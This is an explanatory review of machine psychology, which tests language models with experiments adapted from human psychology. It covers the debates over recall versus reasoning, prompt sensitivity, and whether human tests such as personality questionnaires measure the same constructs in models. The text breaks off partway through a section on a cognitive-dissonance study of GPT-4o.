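# Machine psychology and its critics: can experiments designed for people tell us how language models work?

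## What is machine psychology, and how did the dispute over it begin?

Machine psychology is the study of AI models through behavioural experiments adapted from psychology. A researcher gives a model a reasoning puzzle, a gamble or a learning game designed for people, then analyses its answers much as a psychologist would analyse a volunteer's. The field developed between 2022 and 2024, and the research group of the cognitive scientist Eric Schulz did much to found it. Critics objected almost immediately. Some suspect that the models merely recall answers from the text they were trained on, or that the results don't hold when someone rewords the question. Others doubt that a human test measures the same thing in a machine, or that behaviour alone can show how a machine works.

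### The model as participant

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as statistical models of human language that predict the next token, for example a word or a character. Given the words "the capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, with a high probability for "Paris". Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating the process to produce a sentence or a page. The prompt is the text that a user supplies for the model to continue.

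Researchers treat a model as a participant by giving it a prompt with the instructions, scenario and options that a volunteer would read in a laboratory. They count the text it generates next as its response. If the experiment has many rounds, each prompt must also list what happened in the earlier ones, because the network does not change during the experiment and has no other record of them.

Calling a language model a "participant" describes its role in an experiment, without implying that it has a mind or is a substitute for people. Ong's (2024) review of how cognitive scientists use language models distinguishes "GPT-ology", the study of the models themselves, from "silicon sampling", the use of simulated respondents in place of human ones. Machine psychology falls under GPT-ology.

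The founders ran such experiments because they were dissatisfied with benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions developers usually use to compare models. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) pointed out that the newest models already scored above people on most standard benchmarks, so researchers were learning less and less from the scores. More important to them, a score shows whether a model solves a task but not how. Psychologists have long had the same problem with people, so they design experiments in which different ways of solving a task lead to different answers.

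A well-known puzzle shows the idea. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball, and the puzzle is to find the ball's price. The correct answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first. A benchmark would count 10 cents like any other wrong answer, while a psychologist would recognize it as the error to expect from someone who trusts a first intuition without checking it.

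### What GPT-3 did in 2023

Binz and Schulz did this work in Schulz's group, Computational Principles of Intelligence, at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Germany. They posted a preprint in June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the article in February 2023. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Several generations of models have since replaced GPT-3, so the results matter now as the founding case of a method rather than as a guide to what current models can do.

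Binz and Schulz began with twelve famous vignettes (short written scenarios that each end in a question) from the psychological literature. In the Linda problem, the reader learns that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and has to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people tend to choose it, and GPT-3 did too. GPT-3 also gave the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle and to the two other puzzles from the same test.

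GPT-3 did better than most people on another test, Wason's card selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, the only cards that could break the rule, while most people choose A and 4.

GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like, because they applied that label to correct answers as well as to typical human errors. A flawless reasoner would also have scored twelve out of twelve, so only the six errors could be evidence that GPT-3 answers as people do. Binz and Schulz were wary even of those, because the scenarios were probably in GPT-3's training text and small changes to them made its answers much worse.

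For this reason they put more weight on four procedurally generated tasks, in which a program creates each item afresh so that its exact text is not in the training data. In one, a two-step game about spaceships and treasure, GPT-3's choices showed signs of planning ahead. The other three went as follows.

GPT-3 chose between two hypothetical gambles in each of more than 13,000 problems from an existing dataset. Binz and Schulz measured its performance by regret, the expected outcome of the best option minus that of the option chosen. For example, if one option pays $100 with a probability of one half and the other pays $40 for certain, the first has an expected value of $50, so choosing the second gives a regret of $10. Only the largest of the four GPT-3 models did better than chance, and it did somewhat worse than people.

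Binz and Schulz then looked for six biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described in human choices. They compared the model's odds of picking an option across carefully matched pairs of problems, and found three of the six:

- a framing effect, where preferences shift with a description in terms of gains or of losses;
- a certainty effect, where a guaranteed outcome wins out over a risky one of slightly higher expected value;
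- an overweighting of differences between small probabilities, so that the step from 1% to 2% counts for more than the step from 41% to 42%.

GPT-3 did not show the reflection effect, in which people usually avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. (Binz and Schulz's list has this the wrong way round.) Its choices did not depend on how a problem was split into stages, and it did not give more weight to a difference between two small sums than to the same difference between two large ones. The comparison followed Kahneman and Tversky's original analysis, which is among the most famous in psychology, so using newly generated problems gives less protection against recall here than in the other tasks.

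In the horizon task, which Wilson and others designed, a player chooses repeatedly between two options that give noisy rewards. The experimenter dictates the first four choices. After that the player has either one free choice or six, and knows which. Unlike a player with one choice left, a player with six has reason to try an option that looks a little worse or a little unfamiliar, because what they learn can guide later choices.

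GPT-3 did better than people, with an average regret of 2.72 over the whole experiment, against 3.24 for people. Someone using the task as a benchmark would record a result above human level and stop there.

The design allows a further step. In some games the four dictated choices give the player three looks at one option and only one at the other. Directed exploration means deliberately choosing the option one knows less about in order to learn about it, and it should show up as a stronger taste for the less familiar option when six choices remain than when one does. Binz and Schulz fitted a logistic regression to the first free choice:

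p = σ(w₁Δ + w₂h + w₃Δh + b)

Here p is the probability of choosing the less familiar option, Δ is the difference between the two options' average rewards so far, h is 1 in long games and 0 in short ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Directed exploration would make w₂ positive, as it is in people. For GPT-3 the estimate was −0.15 with a standard error of 0.27, which gives no evidence of directed exploration. Binz and Schulz concluded that the model did not use it at all. That is slightly too strong, because an interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from about −0.7 to 0.4, so they could have missed a modest effect.

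GPT-3 did show some random exploration, meaning that chance played a part in its choices and sometimes led it to pick the option that looked worse. People explore randomly more often when the game is long. GPT-3 did not, and the length of the game seems to have had no effect on its choices.

The breakdown of regret by game length is consistent with this. In short games, the model's regret was indistinguishable from that of the human players. In long games, GPT-3 started with lower regret, but people improved more and had caught up by the end. Plausibly, people gave up some reward early on to gather information they used later, and the model's better average came partly from not doing so.

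**Causes.** The last task tests the difference between seeing and doing. Waldmann and Hagmayer, the psychologists who devised it, showed people 20 observations of three variables, A, B and C, and then told them how the variables were connected. In one condition, A causes both B and C. Someone who sees that B is active can infer that A probably is too, which makes C more likely, so P(C | B) is greater than P(C). Someone who switches B on by hand learns nothing about A, so C is as likely as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(C | do(B)) = P(C), where "do" means setting a variable from outside and removing the influence of its usual causes. In the other condition, B causes A, which causes C. Neither A nor C causes B, so seeing and doing should produce the same prediction.

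Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a version of this task about substances in wine casks. In the first condition, most of its predictions looked right, though it failed to lower its estimate of C after seeing that B was inactive. In the second condition, it made the same predictions as in the first. It had not used the description of the causes, and Binz and Schulz judged that its earlier successes were probably accidental. If they had run only the first condition, they might have concluded that GPT-3 understood cause and effect.

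### The commentary and the letter

PNAS also published a commentary on the study, *Probing the psychology of AI models* (Shiffrin and Mitchell, 2023). Richard Shiffrin is a psychologist at Indiana University who has worked on human memory for decades, and Melanie Mitchell studies artificial intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute. They accepted the case against benchmarks and added that many popular ones contain accidental regularities that let a system be right for the wrong reasons, and that systems that match people on such tests have rarely matched them more broadly. They called Binz and Schulz's work an "admirable first step" and thought the approach could bring a "sea change" in how researchers evaluate AI, provided someone showed that it could produce deep understanding.

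They complained that the study had not met this condition. Ideally, they wrote, Binz and Schulz would have used the results to explain why GPT-3 got some problems right and others wrong. They softened this criticism by acknowledging that behavioural scientists have used such experiments on people for more than a hundred years and still have a long way to go.

The complaint is fair, though it applies unevenly. The horizon task did show which human strategy was missing from GPT-3's choices, but not why it was missing. Binz and Schulz suggested that people learn by acting on the world and asking questions, whereas a language model passively takes in text, which makes exploration and causal knowledge hard to acquire. They tested no model that had learned differently, so this remained a conjecture. It also doesn't explain GPT-3's successes, which came from the same passive training.

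Shiffrin and Mitchell also doubted that GPT-3 reasoned explicitly in the way some people do. A person with time and motivation might use logic on the card task, or imagine turning each card to see what it would reveal. Both approaches usually involve manipulating information in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and GPT-3 has no such component. They qualified this contrast because what enters working memory comes largely from long-term memory, and people and language models may both be drawing on correlations in an enormous number of past instances.

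This doubt is more dated than the rest of the commentary because it concerned a model that answered straight away. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how models reason better when the prompt ends with a request to think step by step. Each step becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so later steps can build on it, and the text partly makes up for the missing store. It is harder to tell whether the written steps are the ones that actually produce the answer.

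Binz and Schulz had already raised most of the caveats in the commentary. The vignettes came from well-known studies that also reported the correct answers and the usual human mistakes, so GPT-3's training data very likely included all of these. Reordering the four cards had also changed GPT-3's answer. Shiffrin and Mitchell observed that people are sensitive to context too, but perhaps not in the same ways.

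In October 2023, PNAS printed *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*, a letter from three cognitive scientists in Italy, Britain and Israel. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) credited Binz and Schulz with advancing the use of psychological frameworks on language models. They also noted the ambiguity in the results: a human-like bias might mean that the model and the person process information alike, or only that the model reproduces what people have written. A list of shared biases cannot by itself show which explanation is right, which is a good reason to extend the research beyond biases, as they propose.

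### How the group answered

Binz and Schulz do not seem to have published a direct reply to Shiffrin and Mitchell. They had already answered the worry about famous vignettes in their 2023 article, with the generated tasks. Readers have to piece together the rest of their answer from the 2024 review, which they wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and from later experiments.

The review by Hagendorff and colleagues defined machine psychology as the direct study of language models' behaviour, which analyses the relation between inputs and outputs using experiments inspired by human psychology, cognitive science and the behavioural sciences. The definition excludes work that looks inside the network, but it allows conclusions about internal mechanisms if they are drawn from inputs and outputs. The field therefore kept the ambition that Shiffrin and Mitchell found unfulfilled.

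The review adds stricter requirements for designing experiments. An experiment should start from a hypothesis that predicts one behaviour if the model has a certain ability or representation and a different behaviour if it doesn't. It also needs controls that rule out other explanations of the behaviour. The two conditions of the causal task are an example. Hagendorff and colleagues distinguish this tradition from questionnaires that ask a model about its own personality or morals. The results of those questionnaires shift so much with the prompt that Hagendorff and colleagues treat them as facts about a model under a particular prompt, not about the model in general. They also criticise their own field, writing that many studies paste published test items into a prompt unchanged or rely on a handful of prompts.

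In a 2025 discussion of AI in science by Binz and colleagues, to which Shiffrin also contributed, Schulz, Binz and others describe a problem with one of the group's later papers. While revising it, they found that they could no longer reproduce their first results, probably because the company that provided the model had changed it. Laboratories that study people do not have this problem in quite the same form. Schulz, Binz and the others recommend open models, which researchers can run on their own machines and identify by version.

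The models being tested have also changed. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, several studies indicate that the human-like biases of earlier models had largely disappeared from the newest ones by 2024. The old puzzles may have become too easy for models that reason better, and the puzzles and their solutions may also have leaked into the training text.

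## Is the model reasoning or recalling, and do the results survive rewording?

GPT-3's training data probably included text about the twelve famous vignettes that Binz and Schulz tested it on, which made its answers hard to interpret. Such exposure can mislead researchers in several ways, and a precaution against one may not prevent the others.

The simplest problem is contamination, in which the training data contain the test, its answers or descriptions of its usual results, and the model reproduces an answer without working it out. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture, Melanie Mitchell distinguishes contamination from "approximate retrieval", a term she takes from Subbarao Kambhampati. In approximate retrieval, the exact question need not be in the training data, because the model interpolates an answer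 from similar questions without having the general ability that the test targets. A model trained on hundreds of puzzles built like the bat-and-ball problem might solve a new one about a pen and a notebook in this way.

A model might also show a bias because the prompt resembles a classic study of that bias. Textbooks describe how people behave in these studies, so the model could reproduce that behavior in the experiment but might never show the bias in ordinary use.

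Rewording a task is the easiest way to check whether a model is reasoning or recalling. A model is prompt-sensitive if its behaviour changes with wording, order or format that should not matter to the task. Such a model was probably not relying on a robust grasp of the problem.

### Small changes to famous puzzles

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz altered several of their own vignettes. GPT-3 had solved Wason's card task when the cards appeared in the order A, K, 4, 7. When the order was changed to 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K. Turning over the K is useless because the rule doesn't apply to consonants, and people who get the task wrong don't usually choose that card.

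The cab problem states that 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green, and asks about the colour of a cab in an accident. GPT-3 gave roughly the right answer to the standard question, which people commonly get wrong. But when Binz and Schulz asked for the probability that the cab was black, GPT-3 answered 20%, although every cab in the problem is blue or green. They also changed the bat-and-ball puzzle to say that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible, and GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost 10 cents.

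The nonsensical bat problem is the weakest of these examples because a person reading quickly might take the second "bat" for a slip and make the usual 10-cent mistake. The card task is the cleanest, since reordering the cards changes neither the problem nor its solution. But it doesn't show why the model failed. A model that had memorized the published version would fail when the cards were reordered, but so might a model that reasoned badly.

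In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made similar changes to theory-of-mind tasks, which test whether someone can work out what another person believes. In one example, he made a container transparent so the other person could see what was inside. GPT-3.5 often answered as if nothing had changed, though later models have done better on such tasks.

### Generated tasks and twelve prompts

Binz and Schulz addressed the problem by using procedurally generated tasks and checking whether the results depended on a single wording. They reran the gambles with twelve prompts, varying the instruction (a question or a request), the currency (dollars, euros or generic coins) and the labels of the options. Because their access to the model was limited, they used a random 2,500 of the 13,000 problems. GPT-3 again did better than chance and worse than people with ten of the prompts, but it did not clearly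 beat chance with the other two.

Binz and Schulz also used twelve prompts for the horizon task, the game of repeated choices between two noisy rewards. They varied the currency and the labels, and replaced a casino story with one about investing in funds. GPT-3 did better than chance with every prompt and better than people with eleven. Its exploration was also mostly stable. It explored randomly to some extent with every prompt, and never did so significantly more in long games than in short ones.

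The investment story made GPT-3 risk-averse, at least when the options were labelled F and J. In all three currencies, the model leaned towards the option it had already seen more often. Binz and Schulz suggested that this was a sensible adaptation, because financial decisions carry high stakes. Writing about investment is also full of advice to be careful, so the story may only have changed the kind of text the model was continuing. Either way, changing the story but not the underlying rewards altered the model's strategy, which a researcher who used only the casino story would have missed.

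They also tested the two-step planning game with a new story, about a musician on a magic carpet. One of the two signs of planning appeared again, and the other pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. They did not vary the prompt for the causal task, so the evidence that GPT-3 fails it comes from a single story about wine casks.

New items rule out recall of those items, but not familiarity with the type of experiment. The horizon task and the two-step task are standard in psychology, and published papers describe how people play them. But familiarity doesn't explain the results very well. In published studies, people use directed exploration in long games, so a model imitating them should have done the same, and GPT-3 showed no sign of it. Binz and Schulz also point out that nobody can beat chance on such tasks without using the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 must therefore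 have used the rewards listed there. The case against recall is weaker for the gambles, because the biases Binz and Schulz tested for are so famous.

In 2024, Julian Coda-Forno, Binz, Schulz and a colleague extended the method to 35 models with CogBench, which uses seven psychological experiments to measure how models behave as well as how well they score. This let the group examine whether a behaviour varied with a model's size or training, which is impossible with GPT-3 alone. Hagendorff and colleagues cite CogBench as an example of how generated tasks reduce contamination. But the models all learned from broadly similar text, so comparing them does little to rule out a shared familiarity with the experiments.

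### The dispute over analogies

The argument over analogies went further because both sides kept running new experiments. It began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which compared people with a later version of GPT-3 on several kinds of analogy problem. The model matched or surpassed people in most settings. One kind uses strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does pqr change to? Most people answer pqs, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

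A model might solve analogy puzzles about the alphabet because both the alphabet and such puzzles are common in its training text. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore invented alphabets, some with the letters in shuffled order and others with symbols such as % and & in place of letters. The rules stayed the same, so someone with a general grasp of analogy should do about as well as before. People did, while the GPT models did substantially worse. The fuller version of the study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), also tested analogies between stories. The order of the possible answers affected the models but not the people, and paraphrasing may also have affected the models more than the people.

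In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already replied to the first report of the alphabet results and to a similar critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. They noted that they had written many of their original problems from scratch, including a new kind of matrix puzzle made of digits, so the model could hardly have copied the answers. They also argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy.

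One of their problems shows why. The shuffled alphabet includes the run k w b f z t and, further on, q a h v g m. If q a h v changes to q a h m, what does k w b f change to? The solver has to notice that m comes two places after v, then find the letter two places after f, which is t. The answer is k w b t. The analogy is easy, but solving it depends on finding positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to have trouble counting.

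GPT-4 alone did worse than people on these problems. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, solving 70 of 120, and typically used the code to look up the positions of letters without being told to. Webb and colleagues got nearly the same result with a second shuffled alphabet they had made themselves, which is good evidence against contamination.

Their comparison is weaker evidence about counting, because they told the plain version of GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning rather than the code.

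Mitchell returned to the question with Claire Stevenson and others in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026). They gave adults, children aged seven to nine and four models the same five types of short letter-string problem in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an ordered list of symbols. The scores are the average percentages of correct answers.

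| Participants | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models did better than the children in the familiar alphabet, and all four did worse with the symbols. Stevenson and colleagues tested the counting explanation by showing the models an ordered list and asking which item came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this well in all three alphabets, even though its analogies had worsened, so trouble with counting cannot fully explain its failures. Llama struggled with the symbols in both tasks, which fits Webb and colleagues' explanation.

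The scoring was a little harsh on the models. If ab changes to ac, gh could reasonably change to gc, on the rule that the last letter becomes c. Stevenson and colleagues counted such literal answers as errors. These literal answers made up 13% of GPT-4o's answers and none of the people's, so part of the gap in scores reflects a different reading of the puzzle.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers capped each answer at ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier. The study is good evidence that those models could not transfer the rules when they had to answer immediately, but it is much weaker evidence about current models, which can reason at length before they answer.

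### What happens when the prompt names the experiment

Inventing new content does not stop a model from recognizing the experiment. In September 2026, Joy Bose, an independent researcher, published *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a study designed to separate the two problems. Bose ran classic experiments in four versions. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook material or an invented equivalent. The released data cover 41,904 trials, including those from two further experiments that Bose set aside because they did not transfer properly to language models.

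One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's conformity study. Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a reference line, after several people working for the experimenter had all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the group about a third of the time. In Bose's version, five scripted agents wrote a wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replied.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed to the group's wrong answer when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials, more than twice the human rate. With invented strings of symbols in place of the lines, it conformed in 39.2%. When it conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it to agree with the group. Two of Meta's Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials in all four versions.

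This looks like a model playing the part of an experimental subject, and the lower figure for invented content suggests that the familiar material helped. Bose acknowledges a simpler possibility, that the word "conformity" in the prompt's phrase "the Asch conformity experiment" may have worked as an instruction to conform. Giving the conformity task the name of a different experiment would help to separate these explanations, but Bose has not yet done so. Without the name, gpt-oss-120B did not conform at all in the textbook version, so the familiar set-up alone was not enough to trigger the behaviour. This should reassure researchers who keep the name of the experiment out of their prompts.

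The results were quite different for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. On Bose's scale, 0 means that the number had no influence and 1 means that the estimate moved all the way to it. People score about 0.49. gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on questions of general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. Naming the experiment made little difference. When the quantity is invented, the number in the prompt is the only information available, so using it may be reasonable. New content is the standard protection against contamination, but here it also changed the task by removing the knowledge that the model needed to resist the anchor.

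The evidence is thin. It all comes from one author, Bose, who tested only open-weight models and ran four of the five completed experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. The contrast between conformity and anchoring may therefore be peculiar to that model. The result for Asch's experiment is better supported, if only because it shows that models differ.

### Why did the biases disappear?

Better reasoning or leaked solutions in the training data could explain why the newest models of 2024 had largely lost the human-like biases. A model could reach the correct answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, 5 cents, in either way. GPT-3's mistakes at least showed which wrong answer it favoured, but when a model answers every vignette correctly, researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether it worked them out or recalled them.

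*Do Large Language Models reason like us?* reports tests of a series of OpenAI models on new variants of the Linda problem and of the test that includes the bat-and-ball problem. The oldest models gave no sensible answers, the intermediate ones often made human-like errors, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. Recall of the published wording can't explain that success, but approximate retrieval still could, because these puzzles are famous and their solutions follow a pattern. When the researchers retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, the scores had changed, sometimes for the worse.

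Bose tested gpt-oss-120B for framing, the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or a loss. The effect was close to zero until the prompt named the experiment, when it rose to 0.62 on the textbook scenario, against about 0.50 in people, and to 0.79 on an invented one. A bias that seems to have disappeared may therefore only be absent under the prompts that researchers happened to use. Bose rules out the explanation that the model merely recalled the textbook figure, because the effect should then have been larger on the textbook scenario. The model may still have learned the general pattern that a framing experiment is supposed to produce. However, each figure rests on a single scenario.

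Useful evidence on how current models handle rewording comes from outside psychology. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They wrote new questions and grouped them in families of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions in a family.

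Part of that drop would occur even if errors were random, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then answer four questions in a row correctly only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. The best current models are probably more consistent than the 86% figure suggests on the written tasks that machine psychologists mostly use. The finished test contains no analogy problems, so it doesn't show whether these models can now carry an analogy into an unfamiliar alphabet.

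## Does a test designed for people measure the same thing in a language model?

Even if a language model answers a new test consistently, researchers can still be wrong about what its score means. In psychology, a construct is something that can't be observed directly, such as extraversion or anxiety, and must be inferred from what people say and do. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. Researchers establish it with evidence from a particular population, so a test that works well for adults may reveal little about small children, let alone a language model.

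### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Psychologists have refined personality questionnaires for decades. The usual theory is that people differ along five dimensions, the Big Five, which include extraversion. Test designers write statements that should reflect each dimension and ask a large sample of people how strongly they agree. They keep the statements whose answers vary together as the theory predicts, then check whether the scores predict behaviour.

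Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write the assumption behind such a test as

X = λW + ε

Here X is the set of answers, W is the trait, λ describes how strongly each answer reflects the trait, and ε covers everything else that affects the answers. A test has measurement invariance if this relation is the same in every group that takes it. Otherwise, two groups can get the same score without having the same amount of the trait. Sühr and colleagues tested whether the relation also holds for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2.

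Sühr and colleagues began with a 50-item questionnaire that includes reverse-worded items. For example, "I am introverted" is a reverse-worded item for extraversion, because an extravert should disagree with it. Respondents answer each item from 1 to 5, and the scorer flips the answers to reverse-worded items by subtracting them from 6. The researchers then calculated each respondent's "agree bias", the average score on the ordinary items minus the average on the flipped ones. Someone who answers 4 to "I am extraverted" and 2 to "I am introverted" scores 4 on both, so their bias is 0. Someone who answers 4 to both scores 4 and 2, so their bias is 2.

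Among 1,015,342 people who took the questionnaire online, the average bias was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of about 1.5, a level very few people reach. GPT-4's bias of 0.6 was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

A model that agrees with both statements has not described itself as extraverted or introverted. Its answers partly reflect a habit of agreeing, but this doesn't show in the final score, because 4 and 2 average 3, the middle of the scale. A model that agreed with every statement would therefore score like a person with a moderate personality.

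In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues gave three models a 60-item test, the BFI-2, and checked whether the responses formed the same five groups of related answers that people's do. This analysis needs respondents who differ from one another, but a model gives nearly the same answers each time it takes the test. To create variety, the researchers added short personas to the prompt, such as "I love to hike", or fixed the answer to the first question. Each model completed 100 questionnaires in each set-up, and none produced the five groups in any set-up.

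The first experiment is more convincing. In the second, the personas may have differed more in their hobbies than in their temperaments, which would blur the five groups with any model. All three models also date from 2023 or earlier. Serapio-García and colleagues found that personality tests worked better on larger models with more instruction training, and that the scores matched the traits expressed in those models' writing.

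### Should researchers stop using human tests?

The same group, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), made a broader objection in the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, which first appeared in 2025. They call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean it was dead.

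Sühr and colleagues think a test designed for people can fail on a model in two ways. The model's answers may relate to the trait differently than people's answers do, as happened with the personality questionnaires. Or the trait may not exist in the model, because psychologists developed the concept to describe creatures with bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a language model lacks personality. But they want researchers to validate a test on models before interpreting the scores, and to develop tests for traits that models do have, some of which may be new.

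Critics also complain that many studies were almost bound to get a positive result. People's average scores on the Big Five lie near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. A model that gives every item the same answer also scores near the middle, so a "human-like" profile is weak evidence that a model has a personality.

This objection is strong against questionnaires but weaker against tasks. Binz and Schulz defined directed exploration in the horizon task as a pattern of choices, so they could look for it in GPT-3 without assuming that the model resembled people in any other way. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, defend experiments of this kind but reject questionnaires, which presuppose that a model shares the cognitive structure built into the scale. Even with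 tasks, the names researchers give their findings can imply too much. GPT-3's cautious choices in the investment story fit the label "risk-averse", but when applied to people the label also implies a stable attitude to risk, which nobody showed that GPT-3 had.

A less radical response is to hold machine psychology to the standards psychologists already use. In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) derived seven requirements from professional guidelines for testing people. A test should give stable results, measure the intended construct and suit the model's form of input and output. The test material should not have appeared in the model's training data. Researchers who compare models or use a translated test need evidence that the test is valid for each model and in each language. They should also describe their procedure, including the exact model, in enough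 detail for others to repeat it.

Löhn and colleagues applied these requirements to 25 studies from 2022 and 2023, and none provided evidence of meeting them all. Most offered no evidence of validity. Nine used altered or new test items to avoid contamination. Changed items need to be validated again, but only one of the nine showed that its new items gave the same results as the old.

Some of the ratings are debatable. Löhn and colleagues recorded Binz and Schulz's 2023 study as having discussed contamination without acting on it, although Binz and Schulz had used procedurally generated tasks to address it. The rating for validity is easier to defend, because Binz and Schulz discussed validity but did not test it.

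### One participant or many?

Psychologists validate a test on a population and then use it to assess individuals. Löhn and colleagues point out that a language model is not quite like either. It resembles a population because it has learned from the writing of millions of people and can contradict itself from one prompt to the next. But on some questions it gives the same answer almost every time, as one person might.

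If researchers treat a model as one participant, a thousand runs show how consistent that participant is, but not how models differ. If they treat each run as a separate participant, they have to explain where the differences between runs come from. Researchers usually create these differences by giving each run a persona, but this doesn't always work. In 2026, *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* described an experiment that matched each run of GPT-5 to a human participant by age, gender and education. The evidence that these details changed how often GPT-5 made errors of probability was "weak at best", so runs with different personas may still be close to repeated runs of one participant.

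Schulz's group avoids part of this problem by tying a model's self-reports to the prompt that produced them. In the 2024 review, Hagendorff and colleagues still see some use for questionnaires, such as describing a model under its default prompt or testing how easily a prompt can steer it.

A year earlier, the group (Julian Coda-Forno, Binz, Schulz and others) had given a model an anxiety questionnaire for *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*. The title applies a clinical term to a machine, but the method was more careful. According to Löhn and colleagues, the group varied the order of the answer options, checked that reworded items gave similar scores, and used text in the prompt to change the model's anxiety score. The group then examined how the model behaved on other tasks. It was the only one of the nine studies that validated its new items.

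The anxiety study is therefore closer to the later review than it first appears, because it treats the score as something a prompt can change and tests whether behaviour changes too. But the link between score and behaviour doesn't establish that the model has anything like anxiety. A gloomy prompt could raise the score and alter the choices without a common state causing both. Löhn and colleagues add that nobody had validated the comparison task on language models either.

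Scores on clinical questionnaires also depend on whether the model recognizes the questionnaire. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (2026) compares scores when the questionnaire was recognizable and when it was not. The scores of GPT-4o models shifted a lot on anxiety and depression. The reasoning model o1 shifted least on those but most on a questionnaire about alcohol, where its answers indicated hazardous drinking only when it could not recognize the test. Because the shifts differed in this way, no single correction would work for both GPT-4o models and o1.

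### Did GPT-4o change its mind about Putin?

The same problem came up in a 2025 exchange in PNAS about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In a classic experiment, participants write an essay against their own opinion and afterwards move towards the position they argued for. According to the theory, they should move further if they believe they chose to write the essay.

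Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team included Mahzarin Banaji, a Harvard psychologist who studies implicit bias. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, and then rated Putin on four seven-point scales. The researchers instructed it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions".

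In the first study, which had 50 runs per condition, the ratings shifted in the direction of the essay. Lehr and colleagues reported the shift as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. Compared with the control essay, d was 2.16 for the favourable essay and 1.80 for the hostile one.

The second study had 150 runs per condition and added the element of choice. Some prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. Others said that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful, because the researchers already had plenty of the other. These are the average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

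| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

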